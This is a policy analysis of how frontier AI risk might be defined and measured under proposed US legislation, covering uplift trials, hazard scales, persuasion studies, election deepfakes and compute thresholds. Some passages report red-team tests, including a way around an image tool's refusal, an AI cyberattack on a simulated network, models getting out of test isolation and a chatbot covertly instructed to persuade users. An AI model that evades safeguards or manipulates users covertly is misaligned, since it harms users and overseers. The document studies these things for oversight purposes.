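Suppose a verifier expects a model to produce $20 billion in benefits, and the worst plausible outcome is an attack that kills 50,000 people. Federal agencies often value a prevented death at around $13 million when they assess safety rules, which puts the loss at $650 billion. With a 1 percent chance of the attack, the expected loss is $6.5 billion and the model passes, but with a 5 percent chance it is $32.5 billion and the model fails. The expected loss equals the expected benefits when the chance is about 3 percent.

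Nobody knows how to tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance for an event that has never happened. An estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, far more than the difference between passing and failing in this example. Khan (2026), who reviewed OpenAI's June blueprint provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, pointed out that neither evaluation methods for the most severe risks nor metrics for loss of control exist yet. Under the bill, each verifier would propose its own metrics when applying for a license, so two verifiers could reach different conclusions about the same model.

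The benefits are also difficult to estimate, and the developer, which knows the most about them, has an incentive to exaggerate them. Drug regulators face a similar problem when they weigh a medicine's benefits against its side effects, but they have clinical trials for a particular disease. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, many of which its developer hasn't thought of.

The comparison of benefits and risks also covers only catastrophic risks, while all of the model's anticipated benefits appear to count, including small conveniences for millions of people. It would therefore exclude the $2 billion in losses from the 400 separate thefts but include the time the model saved each of those 400 companies.

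This standard also allows a more useful model to carry more risk. A model worth $500 billion could pass with an expected loss of $100 billion, even if a $10 million filter would remove most of the danger. Courts in negligence cases often ask whether a further precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. That is a better test, and verifiers could apply it more easily because they would only need to compare the model with a safer version of itself, not work out its total value to society.

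The bill gives verifiers some reason to be careful. A verifier can lose its license if models it approved turn out to fall short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Some weighing is unavoidable, because a rule that allowed no risk would prohibit every capable model. But "outweigh" sounds more precise than it is. In practice, verifiers would probably judge whether a developer's precautions are reasonable and attach a calculation to that judgment.

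### Measuring uplift

The bill counts a model's help with a weapon only if that help is not publicly available. Testing for this is close to measuring uplift, because in a typical uplift trial the group without the model can still use the internet.

Researchers can express the result as a difference or as a ratio, and the choice matters when success is rare. If the model raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the difference is only 0.2 percentage points, but three times as many attempts succeed. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, the ratio is arguably more important.

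*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomized trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks with or without access to large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots. The main outcome was whether they completed several tasks that together modeled a workflow virologists use. About 5 percent of those with LLM access did, compared with about 7 percent of those without, so the LLMs produced no measurable gain.

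These percentages represent only four or five people in each group. By the standard formula, a trial needs more than 400 people per group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling from 5 to 10 percent, and this one had fewer than 80. The trial is therefore weak evidence that models give no uplift. When the researchers pooled the results across tasks, they estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 (a decrease) to 2.62. People with models also found it easier to start tasks and got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

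Results are very different for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience did longer tasks, usually one each. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

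The two studies probably found different results mostly because laboratory work requires hands-on skill. A model can explain why a cell culture died, but a beginner still has to notice that it is dying and handle it correctly the next time. For a biological weapon, the laboratory trial is closer to the harm that the bill describes, so a fourfold gain on a written test does not show a fourfold gain in the ability to cause an epidemic. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those of late 2026. It also included no experts, and a small amount of help might matter much more to someone who already has laboratory skills.

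A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so a test can come much closer to the real thing. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute asked Anthropic's model to take over a simulated company network. The attack involved 32 steps and would take a human professional an estimated 20 hours. The model was the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

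This test measured what the model could do alone, so it is more relevant to the bill's clause about autonomous cyberattacks than to the one about helping people build weapons. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model could take over a small, poorly defended network, but doesn't establish that it could take over a well-run bank's. Evidence from outside a simulation came later, when the models in the Hugging Face incident got into a real company's systems.

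### Why people dispute the results

Even a well-designed test measures only what a model can do, and almost every ability in this field, such as finding security holes, is dual use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. To estimate the risk, an evaluator also has to predict who will use the model and how quickly defenders will act on what it finds. OpenAI argues that AI now gives defenders a temporary advantage, a "defender's window", and wants them to have advanced models quickly. If OpenAI is right, delaying a model could make attacks more damaging. OpenAI sells access to these models, but its argument deserves some weight, and under the bill a verifier would have to count defensive uses among the benefits.

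Elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities, takes skill that novices often lack. In the computer-based biology study, models working alone often did better than novices working with them, so the novices evidently weren't getting the most out of the models. The laboratory trial's write-up raises the same concern and suggests giving participants more training in future. A determined attacker would have months to practice. But a test in which experts get the best possible answer from a model may overstate the danger from an ordinary criminal, so a good evaluation should report both novice and expert results.

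The result also depends on the safeguards. OpenAI reduced them for its internal cybersecurity tests to see everything the models could do, so the tested models behaved differently from the public versions. Both versions matter under the FRONTIER Act. To judge the risk of offering a model online, an evaluator should test it with safeguards on and see how easily users can get around them. The evaluator should also test it with safeguards off to judge the risk from theft or from publishing the weights, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards. A company that reported only the more favorable result could make a dangerous model look safe. Testing without safeguards is also dangerous, as Hugging Face discovered.

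Outsiders often cannot check any of this. The federal review relies on a classified cyber threshold, and *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) notes that the unpublished framework leaves unclear which models the review covers. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology has asked the government to publish the review's parameters. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

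Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would itself be dangerous. The FRONTIER Act would let developers redact their reports to protect national security, public safety and trade secrets, among other things. But evaluators can withhold the dangerous details and still publish how many people or attempts a test involved, what the comparison was, whether safeguards were on and how often the model succeeded. The British institute published most of this for its simulated attack without giving instructions for carrying one out. Without at least this information, neither Congress nor a rival developer can tell whether a model passed because it was safe or because the test was easy.

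### A graded scale

The FRONTIER Act distinguishes only between catastrophic risk and all other risk. It lets each developer identify its own thresholds for when a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy proposal, would replace the companies' thresholds with a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would jointly write and publish it within six months.

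The proposal borrows from two existing systems. The Energy Department sorts its nuclear facilities by whether an accident could have effects beyond the site, across the site, or only in the immediate area. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes four biosafety levels for laboratories, ranging from basic precautions for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill to sealed rooms and protective suits for the most dangerous viruses.

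Such a scale would fix some of the problems with the single threshold. Developers could no longer choose baselines that make their own models look safe. A model just below the catastrophic level would still need substantial safeguards, whereas the $1 billion threshold treats a $950 million risk much like no risk. If the agencies based the levels on what a model can do, they also would not have to decide what counts as a single incident. A model that can reliably break into ordinary company networks could be assigned the same level whether one criminal uses it or 400 do.

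The comparison with nuclear material is limited. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and its physical properties stay the same, but there is no equivalent measure for a model, not even training compute. The same model can become more capable after release when users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it, so an agency would need to reassess levels regularly. Placing a model at level two or level three would also require tests, so every dispute about elicitation and safeguards would affect the scale too. The proposal would have agencies test the levels against real incidents, which should help with cyberattacks, where there are plenty of incidents to learn from, but much less with biological weapons. Six months seems optimistic for agreement among that many agencies.

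To check the safeguards, the proposal would station federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models. The idea comes from the oversight of large banks and nuclear power plants, where government staff work on site. The examiners would have full access to facilities and models and would review safeguards during development. An examiner at OpenAI might have questioned the isolation of the test systems before the models reached Hugging Face, while an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss such a problem.

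The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from early December 2026, would also put government evaluators inside companies, while the revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Evaluators inside a company would see more than outside verifiers, but after years there they might come to share its outlook. They would also be hard to hire, because someone who can find the weak point in a frontier model's safeguards could earn far more working for the company.

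Full access would give federal officials an unusual amount of power over companies whose products answer questions about politics. The proposal responds by pledging that oversight would be "strictly focused on national security, not content moderation or business decisions". Avoiding content moderation should be fairly easy, given the three subjects of the hazard scale. An examiner has to read a model's answers to find out whether it would help someone make a nerve agent, but does not need to know how it describes the president. Avoiding business decisions is less realistic, because an examiner who finds a model's safeguards inadequate is bound to affect when the company can sell it.

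The proposal includes no way to enforce the pledge. Its protection comes from its short list of subjects, which a later administration could try to lengthen by describing foreign propaganda, or domestic speech that resembles it, as a threat to national security. A statute could make this harder by fixing the list of hazards and forbidding examiners to test or record a model's political views. The FRONTIER Act's list of causes already has a similar effect. For example, the Act would not cover a riot that killed 60 people after someone used a model to spread a false rumor. The death toll would be high enough, but writing the rumor is neither help with a weapon nor an autonomous crime, and nobody would have lost control of the model.

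## Defining harm to public discourse

Harm to public discourse means damage to how citizens inform themselves and argue. It has no unit of measurement comparable to the casualties or dollars that a definition of catastrophe can start with. People use the phrase for at least six different things, including a fake recording of a senator, a chatbot that leans left, and a chatbot that refuses to write a conservative speech. Each kind of harm needs its own test, and often a different judge.

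| Harm | What a test could measure | Baseline | Who could judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and deepfakes | Whether a tool makes convincing fakes and whether viewers believe them | What the person really said or did | The person shown, or a court |
| False claims about voting | Errors about dates, places and eligibility | Official election rules | Election offices |
| Covert influence campaigns | How far the material spreads and what it changes | The same campaign without AI | AI companies, social media platforms, intelligence agencies |
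| Mass persuasion | Changes in opinions, actions or votes | No conversation, or an ordinary campaign ad | Researchers running randomized trials |
| Political slant | Differences between answers to matching left-wing and right-wing requests | Equal treatment, or factual accuracy | Nobody whom both parties trust |
| Suppression of lawful views | Refusals of lawful political requests | Refusals of matching requests from the other side | Nobody whom both parties trust |

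Political neutrality is harder to test than accuracy about a candidate's words or a polling place's address, because no official record shows how a neutral chatbot would answer a question about abortion.

### Fakes and false voting information

A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, recording or video of someone doing or saying something that never happened. According to Deck (2026), campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That is more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, but the ratio is not very informative because the 2024 figure must have been only about $60,000. The total also does not measure deception, since an AI-generated ad need not mislead anyone about what is real.

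It is hard to know whether the fakes changed many votes. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas, and an article by Javaid (2026) was headlined *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. But a candidate can lose votes to a fake and still win, and nobody can rerun the election without the fake. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts also worry voters will start to doubt genuine footage. Measuring that would require showing people real clips and counting how many they think are fake.

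Testing what the tools will produce is easier. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests that the Brennan Center, a liberal law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. The testers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines, noncitizen voting and similar subjects. All six refused to endorse the claims, even under pressure. But every tool they asked for images, audio or video produced convincing fakes, including a forged federal memo about millions of ineligible voters and a picture of an invented raid on people registering voters.

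Some refusals were easy to get around. When the testers asked Runway's tool for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew ordinary mail instead, but Google's Gemini then added the ballots when asked. By October, ChatGPT was answering election-fraud prompts with cartoons, and Gemini had stopped visibly watermarking its images.

These tests do not show how many voters would believe the fakes or how much the tools add to what people could already do. Anyone with a word processor could forge a memo long before chatbots existed. A better test would be an uplift trial in which strangers judged the fakes. The tools would probably help much more with video than with memos.

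A local election office can usually say whether a claim about how to vote is correct, but a simple count of errors would penalize harmless mistakes. When the Brennan Center asked Claude whether someone could rig an election by bribing a single election worker, Claude correctly explained why this is implausible. It also said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires, but this error seems unlikely to prevent anyone from voting. A sensible measure would count only errors that could stop an eligible person from voting or invalidate their ballot, such as a wrong date.

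### Covert influence campaigns

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics "without revealing the true identity or intentions" of the people behind them. The definition depends on concealment because the content is often unremarkable. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes probably Chinese accounts that used ChatGPT to write comments and draw cartoons criticizing American tariffs and technology policy. Many Americans also criticize tariffs, and a reader could not tell their comments from the covert ones.

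In October 2026 OpenAI reported on two larger campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, which Antoniuk (2026) summarizes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The Russian operators ran a fake research organization in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there, and its local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. At least some of their false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

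The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. They also used ChatGPT to write batches of social media comments, which received few likes or replies. The articles probably did better because appearing in real publications gave them credibility, which the operators could have gained without AI.

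OpenAI concluded that both campaigns closely resembled campaigns from before AI, though AI made some of the work easier. Employees in Latin America seem to have written much of the fake center's published material themselves. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). If the right baseline is the same campaign without a model, the model's contribution looks modest.

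Bot Mutiny also reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category 5 on the six-level Breakout Scale, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted. The scale grades a campaign by how far its material spreads beyond the community where it started. This helps in deciding which campaigns to investigate, but a story can spread widely, and even draw an official denial, without changing many minds. Outsiders also have to take much of this evidence on trust, because only OpenAI can see what the operators typed.

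### What the persuasion experiments measured

*Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on persuasion by chatbots in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study, drew on 76,977 responses from British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for up to ten turns with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues. A model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and a model told to supply facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

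The results weaken the case for a release standard based on training compute. Ten times more compute added about 1.6 points of persuasion, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also gave a small downloadable model, Llama 3.1 8B, a helper model that chose the most persuasive of at least twelve draft replies. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched or beat the older GPT-4o. Training Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of the 10^26 operations that trigger the state frontier laws.

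The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. But telling a model to fabricate facts did not make it more persuasive. Errors may be a by-product of making many claims quickly, in which case banning false claims would not make chatbots much less persuasive.

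In the *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). A co-author told Science in Poland that the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump, and the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The points are on a 100-point preference scale, so a 2.3-point shift does not mean that 2.3 percent of voters changed sides. These effects were about four times those of traditional ads in 2016 and 2020, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

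Effects were larger in a related experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, perhaps because fewer people had firm views about it. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results may not carry over to ordinary life.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were offered prizes of up to £1,000. The models moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. A model limited to human speed and message length did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching, so the models' advantage probably came from the number of claims they made. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

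Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two studies, people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign after a persuasive chat than after a chat about a neutral topic. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A test that recorded only opinions would miss this effect. But campaign volunteers also try to get supporters to act, and doing so is not obviously a harm.

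### From persuasion to votes

In all of these experiments, participants had agreed to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a situation closer to what worries many critics, in which a company secretly instructs its chatbot to push a policy. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally.

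The hidden campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation, which the researchers gave to another group at the end, moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the campaign's effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the conversation's effect to about 21 points.

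The chatbot had few openings to bring up the policy, and four in ten people in the stealth group never saw it mentioned. Even among people who saw the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. Users in the stealth group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this could lose customers.

The experiment covered one fairly obscure policy, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company that retrained its model to persuade might change more minds. The study also measured attitudes rather than behavior, so it cannot rule out effects on turnout or petitions. Still, it is the best evidence so far on hidden persuasion in ordinary use, and it suggests that laboratory results greatly overstate the danger.

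A rough calculation shows why reach matters. Suppose a state has 4 million voters, and a campaign persuades 1 percent of them to have a serious conversation with its chatbot. If the conversation changes 5 votes in every 100, the campaign gains 2,000 votes. If two-thirds of the effect fades before election day, it gains fewer than 700, enough to decide only a very close race. If the same chatbot reached 20 percent of voters, the campaign would gain more than 13,000 votes, even after the same fading. Reach that wide seems unlikely now. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation.

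None of these studies measured damage to an election. Even a reliable estimate of changed votes would not establish harm, because newspapers, candidates and friends change votes too. A voter who switches sides after hearing accurate information from a chatbot has arguably benefited. To call persuasion harmful, a regulator would need to identify something wrong with the method, such as lying or concealment.

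### Slant and suppression

A chatbot can also favor one side without anyone asking it to argue. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. That was obvious without careful testing. Bias is harder to detect when a model writes three good paragraphs of arguments for one party and two weak ones for the other.

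Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test of whether models treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. An automated grader compares a model's responses to paired requests from opposing sides. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4, according to Fortune (2025).

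Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the grader. When it tried GPT-5 as the grader on 250 prompts, the two models' grades differed most for Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Whether such an answer counts as unequal treatment is as much a political question as a technical one, because evading a request is one way to suppress a view.

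Equal treatment is also a questionable baseline when the evidence favors one side. If one user asks for an essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another asks for the opposite, two equally confident essays would treat the users equally, but the first essay would be false. Using accuracy as the baseline leads to a different dispute. In Lin's experiments, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country studied. The experiments alone cannot establish whether the right has weaker facts on its side, as a Democrat might conclude, or whether the models or the fact-checkers absorbed the left's view of the facts, as a Republican might answer.

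Suppression needs its own measure, because a test for equal treatment of both sides would miss a model that refused every political request. A separate test could count how often a model declines lawful requests, such as requests for a speech against immigration or a cartoon of the president. The Brennan Center's testers wanted firmer refusals for some election images, but a satirist who needs a picture of ballot-stuffing would consider the same refusals a failure.

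### Four official definitions

The European Union's 2022 Digital Services Act uses the broadest language. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The law does not define civic discourse or say how large a negative effect has to be. Outside auditors check the companies' assessments, and the European Commission can fine companies up to 6 percent of their worldwide turnover. Both a flood of false stories and the deletion of too many true ones could count as harm to civic discourse. The same article lists harm to freedom of expression as a separate risk, so companies have to consider both. The duty applies to large services, so publishing a model's weights does not trigger it.

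The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to models. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most advanced models must assess four main risks, one of which is "harmful manipulation". The code describes this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. It particularly emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

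A developer could test for this by running experiments like those Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *Science*, which makes the code much more practical than Article 34. But "distortion" implies an undistorted belief to compare with, and the code does not specify one. Each developer proposes its own limit for acceptable risk, under the supervision of the Commission's AI Office. The mention of personalized targeting may also be misplaced, since the *Science* study found that giving a model information about the user added only about 0.4 points.

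The United States has an official definition of political slant in Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025. The order allows federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, and says that the government should be hesitant to regulate what models do in the private market. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

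The order's examples of harm include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while doing so for other races. Its description of DEI goes beyond distorting facts about race or sex to include "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars disagree about how much these concepts explain, so a model that discussed them fairly might satisfy the truth-seeking principle but still worry a cautious vendor.

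The White House budget office issued its guidance in December 2025 and told agencies to update their buying procedures by March 2026. Vendors must at least provide an acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, instructions for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, including the vendor's own bias tests and details of how it trained the model. The order directs the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing such documents without revealing model weights, and to make exceptions for national security systems where appropriate. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke the principles and did not fix the problem, the vendor must pay for removing the system.

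Neither document sets a numerical test for neutrality. In practice, an agency would probably rely on what the vendor discloses and on complaints from its own staff. This is fairly mild regulation, but it gives a vendor little idea of what counts as neutral, and officials of a different party could apply the same words quite differently.

China's definition is the most exact. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, lists 31 safety risks for generative AI services. Some are familiar, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy, but the list begins with content that violates "core socialist values", including by inciting people to subvert state power or damaging the country's image. The standard is formally a recommendation, but providers use it to prepare for a government safety assessment, which they must pass before publicly releasing chatbots that could influence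 public opinion.

A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks. It must test the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The provider must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. It must test the model on at least 300 of each, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether.

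This definition solves the measurement problem that the other three leave open, and evaluators anywhere could easily copy its method of using question banks, samples and limits on both kinds of mistake. But the scores are meaningful only because the Chinese state has decided which political answers are acceptable. A model would score higher for suppressing history, for example by refusing to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

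### Opposite harms and a narrower definition

American politicians disagree about which of these harms matters most. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, has pressed AI companies about election deception, while critics on the right accuse the same companies of building models biased against conservatives, as Tech Policy Press reports. If a chatbot declined to write an article claiming that Democrats stole the 2020 election, many Democrats would call the refusal a safeguard and many Republicans would call it censorship. A law against "harm to public discourse" would let one administration require such refusals and the next forbid them.

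A narrower definition could cover only two kinds of deception, about who is speaking and about how to vote. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bill in Congress that OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* supports, comes close to covering the first kind. It would prohibit knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated content involving federal candidates as part of federal election activity.

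The narrow definition handles some cases well. If a caller uses a governor's cloned voice to tell voters that the polls close at ten when they close at eight, the governor can confirm that the voice is fake and the election office can confirm the time. Nobody has to decide which party is right. Members of both parties have reason to want such a rule, because voters of either party could be targeted.

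It is less clear whether an ad is materially deceptive when an AI-generated double of a candidate reads aloud posts that the candidate really wrote. The performance is still fake, and a sneering tone could make the candidate look cruel. A small label might keep some viewers from being misled, but others would never notice it.

Voting procedure has a similar gray area. An election office can correct the claim "Noncitizens may vote in this election" because it is about the rules. "Noncitizens are voting in this election" is about what people are doing, and it has been central to partisan argument for years. A workable definition would cover only the first claim, even though the second may do more to reduce trust in elections.

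Even a neutral rule would affect the two parties unequally. Groups affiliated with Republicans produced 90 percent of the AI-generated ads in 2026, so a strict rule on deepfakes would probably have affected Republican campaigns more. Republicans could reasonably suspect the motives of Democrats who proposed such a rule. So although the narrow definition removes much of the argument about political truth, some of the argument about partisan advantage would remain.

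It would also leave out honest persuasion and most political slant. Covert slant is harder to classify. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, users knew that they were talking to a chatbot but not that someone had told it to change their minds. A definition of deception about the speaker could include such hidden instructions. The "woke AI" order already points in that direction by allowing ideological judgments that users can readily find out about, and the EU's code gives special weight to influence that people cannot detect. Politicians who disagree about which slant is harmful might still agree that a company should disclose any slant it has deliberately added.

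Auditors could look for undisclosed instructions by sending a chatbot the same questions every week and checking for sudden political changes in its answers, much as Velez and colleagues suggest. This would work best against deliberate campaigns. A model can also pick up a slant from its training data without anyone intending it, in which case the company has no instruction to disclose.

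## Which models are reviewed before release and how the review runs

A federal review needs a rule for which models it covers. Under the three state frontier laws and the main bills in Congress, coverage depends on the amount of computation used to train a model. Executive Order 14409, the basis of the current voluntary review, instead relies on a classified test of how well a model can hack.

### Counting the arithmetic

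The usual threshold is 10^26 training operations. A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will exceed it, because training compute is roughly 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often less than a word long, that the model learns from. The factor of 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

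A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4 percent below the threshold of 10^26. Its developer will probably then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. If this stage takes another 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.06 × 10^26, which is above the threshold.

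The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would count the original training run together with any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification." This is sensible because models learn much of their skill at long tasks, including breaking into computers, through reinforcement learning.

The rule of thumb is too rough to settle a case this close. It leaves out some of the arithmetic, and it should count only the parameters used for each token, which in many models are a small share of the total. A model with 2 trillion parameters that used 100 billion of them at a time would need about 2.4 × 10^25 operations for the same 40 trillion tokens, a quarter as many as the 400-billion-parameter model. The bill's definition includes no method for counting operations, and it doesn't mention the computing used when a large model writes training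 material for a smaller one. That material can give the smaller model much of the large model's ability with relatively little training computation.

The wording might also cover organizations not usually considered frontier developers. If a hospital downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train and adjusts it slightly on its own records, the adjusted model is over the threshold because the operations from the original training run count toward its total. It is unclear whether the hospital has "trained" a frontier model and would therefore have to report safety incidents to the Commerce Department.

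A developer's finances over the past 36 months determine which tier of duties it has if it is above the threshold. Each tier includes the duties of the previous one and adds more.

| Tier in the FRONTIER Act | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by the day of deployment; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
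| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register with the Commerce Department; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verifier |

A company has to meet both financial tests to move up a tier, so a laboratory that had spent $12 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest one. It would not need a safety framework, auditor or verifier, and if it used its model only internally, it would not have to publish a report on the model. A test based on spending alone would cover such a laboratory, which could train a model as dangerous as any other company's.

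The Commerce Department can raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but cannot lower them. The bill requires the department to review all of them at least every two years and to take more efficient training methods into account, although greater efficiency is a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a new method halved the compute needed for a given ability, a developer could match the 400-billion-parameter model with 5.3 × 10^25 operations and have no duties under the bill. The sponsors may have wanted to stop the department from gradually extending the rules to small companies, but a minimum level of spending could also do that.

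*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes compute as "a screen, not a definition of risk". Officials can use it to choose which models to examine, provided they also test what those models can do and can update the criteria. The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which the 400-billion-parameter model would exceed even before reinforcement learning.

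### A secret test of hacking ability

Under the order, the director of the NSA uses the agency's classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as covered frontier models. The order does not mention compute, so it can cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking and leave out a huge one that is not. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) calls such a benchmark a sounder basis for review than Biden's 2023 order had.

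It is also harder for a developer to plan around, because nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it. The order's threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

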